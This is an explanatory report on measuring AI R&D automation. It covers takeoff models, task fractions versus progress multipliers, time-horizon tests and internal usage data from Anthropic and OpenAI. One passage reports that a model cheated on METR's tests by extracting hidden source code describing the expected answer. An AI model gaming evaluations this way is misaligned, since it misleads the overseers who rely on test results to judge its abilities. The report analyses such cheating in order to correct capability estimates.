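# Evidence for how much of AI research is automated and how much AI speeds it up

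## What the two numbers measure

AI research and development is the work of building and improving AI systems. Researchers choose ideas to test, write code for experiments, run them on large clusters of chips and interpret the results. AI systems now do part of this work, especially the programming. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls any such use "AI R&D automation", from an AI system suggesting hypotheses to a team of artificial researchers carrying out an entire project.

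AI that speeds up AI research brings better AI sooner, and the better AI may speed up research further. A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI capabilities grow once AI contributes to AI research, and it needs a number for how far AI has already taken over the work. Some models use the automated task fraction, which is the share of AI research work, under a stated weighting, that AI can do or does in place of people. Others use a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI capabilities advance with AI's help than without it. People easily confuse the two, but an AI that did half of all research work would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

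### What takeoff models do with them

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), presents an early takeoff model built on task fractions. The model estimates how long the world would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. At each small time step, it calculates the "effective compute" of the largest training run, which is the computing power used in training, scaled up for the quality of the algorithms. It then converts effective compute into the percentage of tasks AI can perform. In Davidson's best-guess case, AI that can perform every task requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can perform 20% of them. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on those that remain, so total research effort rises, algorithms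 and chips improve faster, and the next step starts from a higher level of effective compute. An observed task fraction would show how far along this path the world already is.

A newer and much smaller model follows the same plan. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, and the fraction of research tasks that AI can automate is the main thing it forecasts. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.)

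AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 about the arrival of superintelligence, rests on a multiplier instead. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define a series of milestones and estimate how long human researchers alone would need to get from each to the next. They then shorten those times by the multiplier. Its definition is a trade of weeks: if a company would need N weeks without AI systems from after 2024 to match the algorithmic progress of one week with them, the multiplier is N. One of their milestones is a "superhuman coder", to which they assign a multiplier of 5. The next is a "superhuman AI researcher", with a multiplier of 25. They guess that people working alone would most likely need about four years to cross the gap. At a constant multiplier of 5 that becomes under ten months. In the simulation the multiplier climbs on the way, and there is a 15% chance that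 the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, so the median comes out at about 0.3 years. (Kokotajlo and Lifland released a revised model in December 2025.)

Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier covers only algorithmic progress. AI capabilities also grow because companies train models on more chips, and AI help with research does little to speed that up. A multiplier on algorithmic progress is therefore larger than the corresponding multiplier on capabilities progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to training compute, so they double a survey answer about overall progress to convert it to their measure. Using a figure for capability growth in a model that takes algorithmic progress as its input, or the reverse, causes an error of a factor of about two, even if the figure itself is accurate.

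### From a faster task to faster progress

Most data on how much AI helps measure its effect at some step on the way from single tasks to the growth of AI capabilities, rather than measuring either input directly. The effect usually shrinks with each step.

Task speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If a programmer needs six hours for a task without AI and two hours with it, the task speedup is 3. Researchers measure it in randomized trials by randomly assigning the tasks on which a person may use AI.

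Researcher uplift is how many times more research output a person produces with AI than without it, before counting limits from computing power. Thomas Kwa, in a July 2026 note for METR, distinguishes it from both the speedup on coding and the quantity of code, since researchers also think, write and talk to colleagues, and producing eight times as much code does not mean producing eight times as much research. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research about an Anthropic model, defines uplift through a hypothetical choice between letting Anthropic keep its AI tools and having every employee work X times faster at everything, including meetings, without AI. The uplift is the value of X at which the company would have no preference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pictures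 each researcher in a "time warp bubble", living through ten days for every day outside. An uplift of 10 in this sense is far more valuable than ten times the staff, because ten people working in parallel do not solve a problem ten times as fast.

Surveyors can ask staff directly about researcher uplift, though the answers depend on the wording. METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI tools at work and asked separately about speed and value. Counts of code measure something between task speedup and researcher uplift. An analyst observes the code and infers the uplift from a model of how coding contributes to research.

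Research pace, the rate at which algorithms improve, depends on both researchers and experiment compute, the computing power used to test research ideas rather than to train the final model. Researchers who think four times as fast on the same chips soon end up waiting for results. Redwood Research models pace as proportional to researcher uplift to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 4 raises research pace by a factor of about 2.15. The exponents are a judgement, and Redwood says the one on uplift could plausibly be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. Chan and colleagues propose measuring something close to research pace, the yearly fall in the computing power that a model needs to reach a fixed score.

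In the last step, Redwood Research attributes two thirds of capability growth to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If algorithms improve 2.15 times as fast and training runs grow as before, capabilities advance (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 times as fast, or a little over 1.75. An uplift of 4 for researchers therefore corresponds to a progress multiplier of less than 2.

Evidence can also come from capability growth. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model, and its rise over time shows how fast capabilities are growing. That rise includes the effect of new staff and new chips, so an analyst has to separate out AI's contribution before calling any acceleration a progress multiplier. Cotra works backwards in this way, from capability growth to the uplift that would explain it. Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy discoveries faster, an effect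 that a single snapshot misses. If the number of researchers and chips keeps growing only at the old rate, the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold progress at its new speed.

### The fixed-list formula

The simplest bridge from a fraction to a speedup is a formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Take a list of work that fills one unit of time without AI. AI makes a fraction f of it s times faster and leaves the rest alone. The untouched part still takes 1 − f, and the other part now takes f/s, so the whole list goes faster by a factor of

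U = 1/((1 − f) + f/s).

Once AI is fast at the tasks it does, U depends much more on the share of work it covers than on further gains in speed. With f = 0.5 and s = 10, the list takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 units of time, and U is about 1.8. Making the AI infinitely fast raises U only to 2, because the other half of the work still takes 0.5 units. Extending the tenfold speedup to 90% of the work raises U to about 5.3.

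The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) makes this assumption explicit by dividing the total time the pre-AI tasks took at the old speeds by the total time the same tasks take at the new speeds. In practice, people change the list. They write more code when code takes less time to write, and then the time saved on the old tasks, the time saved on the new tasks and the gain in value are three different numbers. The "with AI" time used to calculate s should also include the time a person spends writing instructions for the AI and checking its output.

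The formula also fails to hold if plentiful work of one type can make up for scarce work of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input, such as code, can stand in for another, such as experiment planning. METR's small model sets it to zero and so keeps the ceiling of 1/(1 − f), which is 2 when AI does half the work. Davidson allows some substitution, with an elasticity of about two thirds. Automating half the tasks then multiplies output by at least 2, and by as much as 8 if AI labor on those tasks is unlimited.

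Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a reason to lean towards the low end. A computer can now invert a matrix in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by anything like that factor, presumably because the other steps of the work still hold it back. Jones adds that how much AI speeds up research will vary by field. Pure mathematics and software design are almost entirely thinking, so very capable AI could speed them up enormously, whereas drug development depends heavily on physical experiments. AI research is a mix of the two, since much of it is software but its experiments need chips and time.

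Kokotajlo and Lifland object to using the formula as a ceiling on progress, as some people do when they argue that research can never go more than ten times faster if AI cannot speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time. The objection is logically right, because the formula counts hours and has no term for better decisions. They imagine an AI that is superb at choosing experiments and useless at carrying them out. Carrying them out might still take half of everyone's time, but progress could more than double if researchers learned enough from each experiment. A progress multiplier can therefore rise while the automated task fraction stays the same. We would need evidence to know whether AI actually chooses experiments that well.

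### What AI can do and what it does

"Automation" can refer to the share of work that AI can do or to the share that it already does. Davidson defines two terms for what AI can do, and a task can meet either definition before anyone has switched to using AI for it. AI can "readily perform" a task if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their engineering and workflow, and could make them within a year if they treated this as a priority. AI can "readily automate" the task if there is also enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who now does it.

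Cost is one reason for the gap. In Jones's model, a research team gives a task to a machine only when a dollar spent on the machine gets more of that task done than a dollar spent on a person. Automation is therefore more likely when salaries are high and less likely when chips are scarce, so two companies with the same AI model could automate different fractions of their tasks. Habit, security rules and the work of setting up new tools can widen the gap further. Chan and colleagues accordingly treat capability tests as leading indicators, or signs of what AI could take over, and use surveys and records of working time to measure what it has taken over.

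Records of AI use are also ambiguous. If a person spends the morning understanding a problem and the afternoon directing an AI that writes all the code, the AI's share of the code is 100%, but its share of the work is unclear. Redwood Research doubts that such shares can be converted into an uplift at all.

The distinction affects what a model predicts, because AI can speed up today's research only if people use it. Davidson's model leaves out the delay between developing an AI system and deploying it. If that delay is long, using a fraction taken from capability tests would make the model overestimate the current pace of research.

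### What an estimate must specify

A figure such as "50% automated" or "twice as fast" is ambiguous unless its author specifies the population and date it covers, how it is weighted, and the baseline without AI.

The population matters because AI helps some people more than others. If it helps mainly with code, a figure for research engineers will be higher than one for the whole research staff, and neither figure necessarily applies to volunteer programmers outside the AI companies. The date matters because the tools keep changing, and an estimate reflects the models people had at the time.

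The fraction of work that AI automates can depend heavily on whether tasks are weighted equally or by time. If a researcher's 40-hour week consists of nine one-hour scripts and one 31-hour job of planning and analysis, an AI that writes the scripts does 90% of the tasks by count but 22.5% by time. For an infinitely fast AI, the fixed-list formula gives a speedup of 10 with the first figure and about 1.3 with the second. The 22.5% figure is the right one to use because f in the formula is a share of time.

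Time shares also need a base date. Once AI writes the scripts, researchers no longer spend time on them, so a new survey of working hours would show the whole week going to work that AI cannot do. Davidson avoids this by weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020, but the list of tasks becomes outdated. Davidson concedes that no fixed set of tasks exists, and Chan and colleagues expect people to move towards checking that experiments were designed and run correctly, which used to take up little of their week.

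The comparison without AI needs the most care because nobody observes it. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a company whose staff and computing power keep growing on their earlier trends. Its researchers may study AI systems as experimental subjects and use them in fixed roles, such as generating training data, but may not use systems from after 2024 to think up, choose or program experiments. Redwood Research compares with no AI assistance, or only what was available in 2020, which would give the same company on the same day a somewhat higher number. Asking how long last week's work would have taken by hand tends to produce still higher numbers, because that work includes jobs nobody would have taken on without AI.

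The table pairs each source of evidence with what it observes and the input it can inform.

| Source of evidence | Quantity it observes | Input it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Whether AI can complete sample research tasks, and its time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% | Automated task fraction, as capability |
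| Usage records | AI's share of the work on record | Automated task fraction, as use |
| Randomized trials | Task speedup on the tasks in the trial | Progress multiplier, by way of researcher uplift |
| Staff surveys | Respondents' own estimates of speed, value or researcher uplift, depending on the question | Progress multiplier, by way of researcher uplift |
| Code output | Code per person before and after AI | Progress multiplier, by way of an inferred researcher uplift |
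| Rates of progress | Growth of a capability index from all causes | Progress multiplier, once an analyst has separated out AI's part |

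## Testing which research tasks AI can do

To estimate an automated task fraction from capability tests, an analyst lists the tasks in AI research and gives each one a weight, such as its share of working hours. The analyst then has an AI attempt samples of each task, decides how often it must succeed for a task to count as automated, and adds up the weights of the tasks that qualify.

### Adding up an inventory

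Take an invented research group that spends 40% of its hours on short tasks, 35% on medium tasks and 25% on long ones. An AI succeeds on 80% of the short tasks, 50% of the medium ones and 10% of the long ones. The simplest total is expected success, which multiplies each share of hours by the matching success rate:

(0.40 × 0.80) + (0.35 × 0.50) + (0.25 × 0.10) = 0.52.

On average, then, the AI completes tasks that account for about 52% of the hours. If an analyst requires 80% reliability, only the short tasks qualify, and they account for 40% of the hours. If the requirement is 50%, the medium tasks also qualify and the share rises to 75%. No tasks qualify at 90%.

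Which of these totals to use depends on the consequences of failure. Expected success suits work in which people can easily spot and discard a failed attempt, such as a small code change with a good set of tests. A reliability bar is better for launching a training run on thousands of chips, where an unnoticed mistake wastes a great deal of money.

The choice of weights can matter even more than the choice of bar. Suppose the short tasks take one hour each, the medium ones ten and the long ones fifty. In every 1,000 hours the group then does 400 short tasks, 35 medium ones and 5 long ones, so short tasks make up 91% of the list by count. Suppose the group's managers attribute 20% of its work's value to short tasks, 30% to medium ones and 50% to long ones. The same test results now give nine different fractions.

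| Weighting | Expected success | 80% reliability required | 50% reliability required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 77% | 91% | 99% |
| Working hours | 52% | 40% | 75% |
| Value | 36% | 20% | 50% |

Only the row for hours fits the fixed-list formula. A model that weights tasks by economic value, such as Davidson's, requires the bottom row, which depends on someone's judgement of what each task is worth.

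### How METR measures time horizons

An inventory needs a success rate for tasks of each length, and METR's time horizon method is the best-known way to get one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current version.

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear goal that a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. Where METR lacks reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or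 times from its own quality checks.

METR then runs the AI six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. With t for the length of the task, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b).

METR fits h and b to the data. When t equals h the formula gives 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. That length is a quarter of h if b is 1, and a sixteenth of h if b is 0.5. For an AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 80% horizon would be four hours in the first case and one hour in the second.

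A horizon measures how difficult a task the AI can manage, not how long the AI can work. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean it has an even chance on each one. METR reports that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 (an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes) always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had varied results on the rest.

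That split changes which tasks meet the reliability requirement. In the invented inventory, the 80% requirement excluded every medium task because their average success rate was 50%. If the medium tasks split as GPT-5's did, the AI would meet the requirement on at least a third of them, which would add about 12 percentage points to the fraction. Some short tasks would be excluded because the AI always fails on them. Applying the requirement to averages can therefore make the fraction too high or too low, but applying it to each task requires several runs per task.

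Comparing time horizons with a research group's timesheet also requires care, because METR bases horizons on how long tasks take contractors who are new to the code, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers. If a job takes a staff researcher four hours but would take a newcomer 16, an AI with a 16-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing it. The AI may have a much lower chance of completing jobs that take the staff researcher 16 hours.

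Horizons also vary with the kind of work. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) gives similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. Task length may not predict success in every collection of tasks. The note mentions SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer would need. An inventory of AI research would need separate curves for programming, analysis and any other work that AI handles unevenly.

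### Reaching the end of the suite

Horizons have grown quickly. Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that horizons grew from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. By then few tasks in the suite were still hard for the model. According to the site tokenfeed, only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. Locating the 50% point requires many long tasks that the model fails, as well as some that it completes. When a model completes nearly everything, a curve that crosses 50% at ten hours may fit the results about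 as well as one that crosses at fifty. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

The problem predates Mythos Preview. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The human times for the longest tasks were also more likely to be guesses. In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in the human times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction of 60% or none at all.

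Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, according to the report Anthropic published with the model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview that cites this report, infers that the model's 50% horizon probably exceeds 40 hours. Three tasks are too few to establish that, since two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

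METR published new results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The tasks in the new suite are more open-ended and much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

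### Tests closer to research

Anthropic has tested its models on work that more closely resembles AI research. With each release, it gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

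Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and recommends using the test only to compare Claude models with one another and with a person. The 52 does not measure a speedup for AI research, or even for training real models. For a task fraction, the result supports counting one item, optimising code towards a fixed target, as something AI can do. Its weight is still the share of their hours that researchers used to spend on it.

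A longer experiment left more of the decisions to the AI. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, finding ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

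Anthropic's next-step test concerns the smaller decisions inside a research session. Its staff picked 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 at which a researcher had taken a detour. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. The models won only about 20% on a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher's choice was strong.

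Ordinary research contains both kinds of moment. If Mythos Preview's suggestions win 64% of comparisons when the researcher's decision was weak and 20% otherwise, they would win half of all comparisons only if about 68% of research decisions were weak. Skilled researchers presumably make weak decisions less often than that. The set of weak decisions also favours any newcomer to the session, because Anthropic chose those moments knowing that the original decision had gone badly, so a second researcher might well have beaten the first too. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since both models faced the same moments and the same kind of judge.

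Good choices of experiment can speed up research on their own, so it helps to measure them separately from programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. The model being tested describes experiments and interprets the results, but only a second AI, the same one in every run, can write and run the code. The eight tasks include curating training data and modelling human preferences, and each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who also relied on the second AI to write and run their code. The best human attempt on each task serves as the baseline.

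A model's score is based on how much computing time it saves. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing time to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model's "compute multiplier" on that task is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 overall, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of tasks, since a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including pay.

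The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, measured against the expert's result and ignoring computing time, has risen much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months across the whole period with no sign of acceleration. Newer models reach an expert's result far sooner than older ones, but their final results are not better by nearly as much. This helps a company that wants many ordinary improvements cheaply more than one stuck on a problem its best people cannot solve.

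Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having an AI classify 540 of the models' chosen submissions. It found no structural component that was new to the literature. The human submissions had none either, so 40 hours of computing may be too little for invention. The best people handled noise better. They measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

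A takeoff model would use the 2.3 on the multiplier side, since better choices make experiment compute go further.

### Judgement without a score to chase

All of TasteVal's tasks have a fast and accurate measure of success, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore rewrote four of the tasks to mention that a score existed but hide its value and how it was calculated. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also disadvantages the models, because the human experts did the original versions, where they could see the score.

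AI does worse still on several tests of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals and checked whether they preferred the same one as experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among people. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The agents matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This method penalises good ideas that nobody pursued, though that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

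METR's November tests included designing new AI evaluations, which is part of AI research. Its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

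Automatic scoring can also credit work that people would reject. In SWE-bench, a standard programming test, a model must fix a reported bug in a real project, and its fix is scored by running the project's own tests. Maintainers rejected half of the passing fixes for poor code quality or for breaking a project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Counting every passing fix as finished work would therefore overstate what AI can do, although a rejected fix may still save a programmer some time.

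Some models get high scores by cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts. Estimates of the fraction of tasks AI can do should count a success achieved by cheating as a failure, because the AI has not shown that it can do the task.

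### Missing tasks and the cost of checking

An inventory covers only the work its author thought to list. Test designers favour jobs with a clear beginning and end, so they tend to leave out choosing a problem, agreeing on priorities with colleagues and noticing that a project is no longer worthwhile. If the invented group's timesheet omitted a fifth of the hours the group actually worked, and AI could do none of the missing work, the expected-success figure would fall from 52% to about 42%.

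Checking also takes time, and a bare success rate leaves it out. Suppose that checking an AI's work takes a quarter of the time the task would take by hand, and that whenever a person finds a failure, they do the task themselves. On short tasks the person then spends 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45 of the old time, a saving of 55%. Medium tasks save 25%. Long tasks would take 1.15 times as long as before, so the group keeps doing them by hand. The total saving is

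(0.40 × 0.55) + (0.35 × 0.25) ≈ 0.31.

The AI can complete 52% of the work but saves the group only 31% of its hours. With infinitely fast AI, the fixed-list formula gives a speedup of 2.1 if we use 52% and 1.4 if we use 31%. Even the 1.4 speedup requires that checking catch every failure and that writing instructions take no time.

Checking would take people less time if AI did more of it or if they trusted AI enough to inspect only a sample of its work. Anthropic now runs an automated reviewer on every proposed change to its code, but it reports that human review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown.

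### What the trends can still show

Most of these problems distort the level of an estimate more than comparisons between models. If a suite's tasks are cleaner than real work, every model benefits, and the better model will usually still score higher. METR notes that the error bars for comparing two models are somewhat smaller than those for either model alone, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn likewise have more confidence in their trend than in any one model's multiplier. When they hid the score, the performance of stronger and weaker models fell by similar proportions, so their data don't suggest a slower trend on messier tasks. The 50% and 80% time horizons have also grown at similar rates.

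This defence works only while the suite still has tasks that the best models fail. Once a test is saturated, it can no longer show whether a new model is better than the last. CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data, went from a success rate of about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later.

A trend in time horizons also has to be converted before it can be used to estimate the share of research work that AI can do, because doubling the horizon does not double that share. If research hours were spread evenly over ten doublings of task length, from one hour to about a thousand, each doubling of the 50% horizon would add 10 percentage points to the share. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the share would rise linearly by about 33 percentage points a year, while the horizon grew exponentially. If most of the hours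 instead went into projects lasting several months, the share would barely change until the horizon reached that length, and would then rise steeply.

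## Counting the work AI already does in AI labs

AI companies keep records of code changes, AI sessions and computing bills. These records show what work staff hand over to AI, including work that test designers didn't think to list. To calculate an automated task fraction for the fixed-list formula from them, an analyst needs two totals, both measured in the hours the work would take people without AI.

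The numerator is the hours of work that AI has taken over. It should include only work the company kept, because discarded work saves no time. The analyst should also subtract the time people spend instructing, correcting and checking the AI. The denominator is the hours of all research work, including meetings, reading and deciding what to do next. Coding tool logs capture little of those activities, so a fraction based on the logs alone is too high.

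### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a job with many steps, such as editing files, running the program and fixing errors.

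The figure covers lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It understates Claude's share of the code written by Claude and people, because the attribution software misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not attributed to Claude include files that other programs generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code as well. This wider count may suit AI research better, since researchers write a lot of temporary code to try out ideas.

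The share of code that AI writes, even if measured exactly, differs from the share of research it does. Suppose a researcher used to spend half of a 40-hour week coding, and every line took equally long to write. If AI now writes 80% of the code, it replaces at most 16 of the 20 coding hours, or 40% of the old week. If the researcher spends four hours on instructions and review, AI saves 12 hours, or 30%. The old week's work then takes 28 hours, a speedup of about 1.4. Using 80% as the share of research automated in the fixed-list formula, with infinitely fast AI, would give a speedup of 5.

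Some lines of code take much longer to write than others. A programmer can write routine set-up code in seconds but spend a day on the one line that fixes a failing training run. If the 80% of lines that Claude wrote were mostly easy ones that would have taken 60% of the coding hours, the ceiling would fall from 40% of the week to 30%. If Claude wrote the hardest parts, the ceiling could approach 50%.

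### Rating tasks instead of lines

Anthropic has since published an estimate for the whole of its AI research and development. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of that work AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. To measure how much of the work AI performs, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had automated them.

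The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise. Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90%, and did none with full autonomy. The automated task fraction is therefore zero, about 26% or more than 90%, depending on which level counts as automated.

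The index weights tasks by human working time, as the fixed-list formula requires, but a speedup also depends on how much of that time AI saves. Suppose Claude saves 80% of people's time on the tasks it leads and 30% on the other 64% or so, where it collaborates. The total saving is

(0.26 × 0.80) + (0.64 × 0.30) ≈ 0.40.

With savings of 60% and 10% instead, the total is only 22%. The jump from under 1% to 26% is similarly hard to interpret. If Claude already did most of the work on many tasks in February and needed only slightly less help by August, a large share of tasks could have moved into the "leads" category while the time saved rose much less.

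Using Claude as the rater adds another uncertainty, because it relies on written records, which contain little of the thinking a researcher did before typing a request. Even so, the index gives some direct evidence that AI's share of the code overstates its share of the research. Claude was leading only about a quarter of the work three months after its share of the code had passed 80%.

### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

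OpenAI published two studies of its own research organisation in 2026. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* appeared on September 6. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* followed on November 18 and sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. In the September study, "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its records cover most, but not all, of their use of coding agents.

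Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The average had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher in the November study, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day.

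OpenAI classifies agent use as an input, along with its cost relative to human labor and how researchers allocate their time. Runtime is an input because it accumulates whether or not the agents achieve anything. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a researcher whose four agents run for a combined 25 hours in one day. The runtime is the same whether they write five useful experiments, write three useful ones and two dead ends, or spend much of the day retrying failed jobs.

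Runtime can also understate the work done. Agents usually work faster than people, so an hour of successful agent time may replace several human hours. If OpenAI switched to a model that did the same jobs in half the time, runtime would fall by half with no loss of output.

Spending on agents has grown faster than runtime. OpenAI values agent use at the API prices that outside customers pay for access to its models. The median researcher used more than $600 worth a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth a day in October. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds a similar recent trend by fitting growth rates to the data. Average runtime less than doubled between the two studies. The comparison is rough, since one figure is a median and the other an average, but it suggests that each hour of agent time became more expensive.

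A change of model could explain part of that. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily use stayed around $150 to $165 from June into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending can rise when people switch to a more expensive model, even if they haven't done more research with it.

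Use is also very uneven. In August, a tenth of researchers each used more than $7,000 worth a day, and together they accounted for more than twice as much spending as the bottom half. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users were reaching $23,000 a day by November. Runtime is similarly concentrated. OpenAI found that by June the top 1% of active users across the company regularly ran agents for a total of more than 60 hours a day. The average of 3.1 agent workdays is therefore probably more than a typical researcher used.

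If a researcher costs a company $1 million a year, or $4,000 for each of 250 working days, agent use of $2,400 a day at list prices would add 60% to that cost. OpenAI can run its own models for less than it charges customers, but the chips that run agents are then unavailable for experiments. The ratio of agent spending to labor cost shows how much a company is willing to put into agents, but even if the ratio is large, the gain in research could be large or small.

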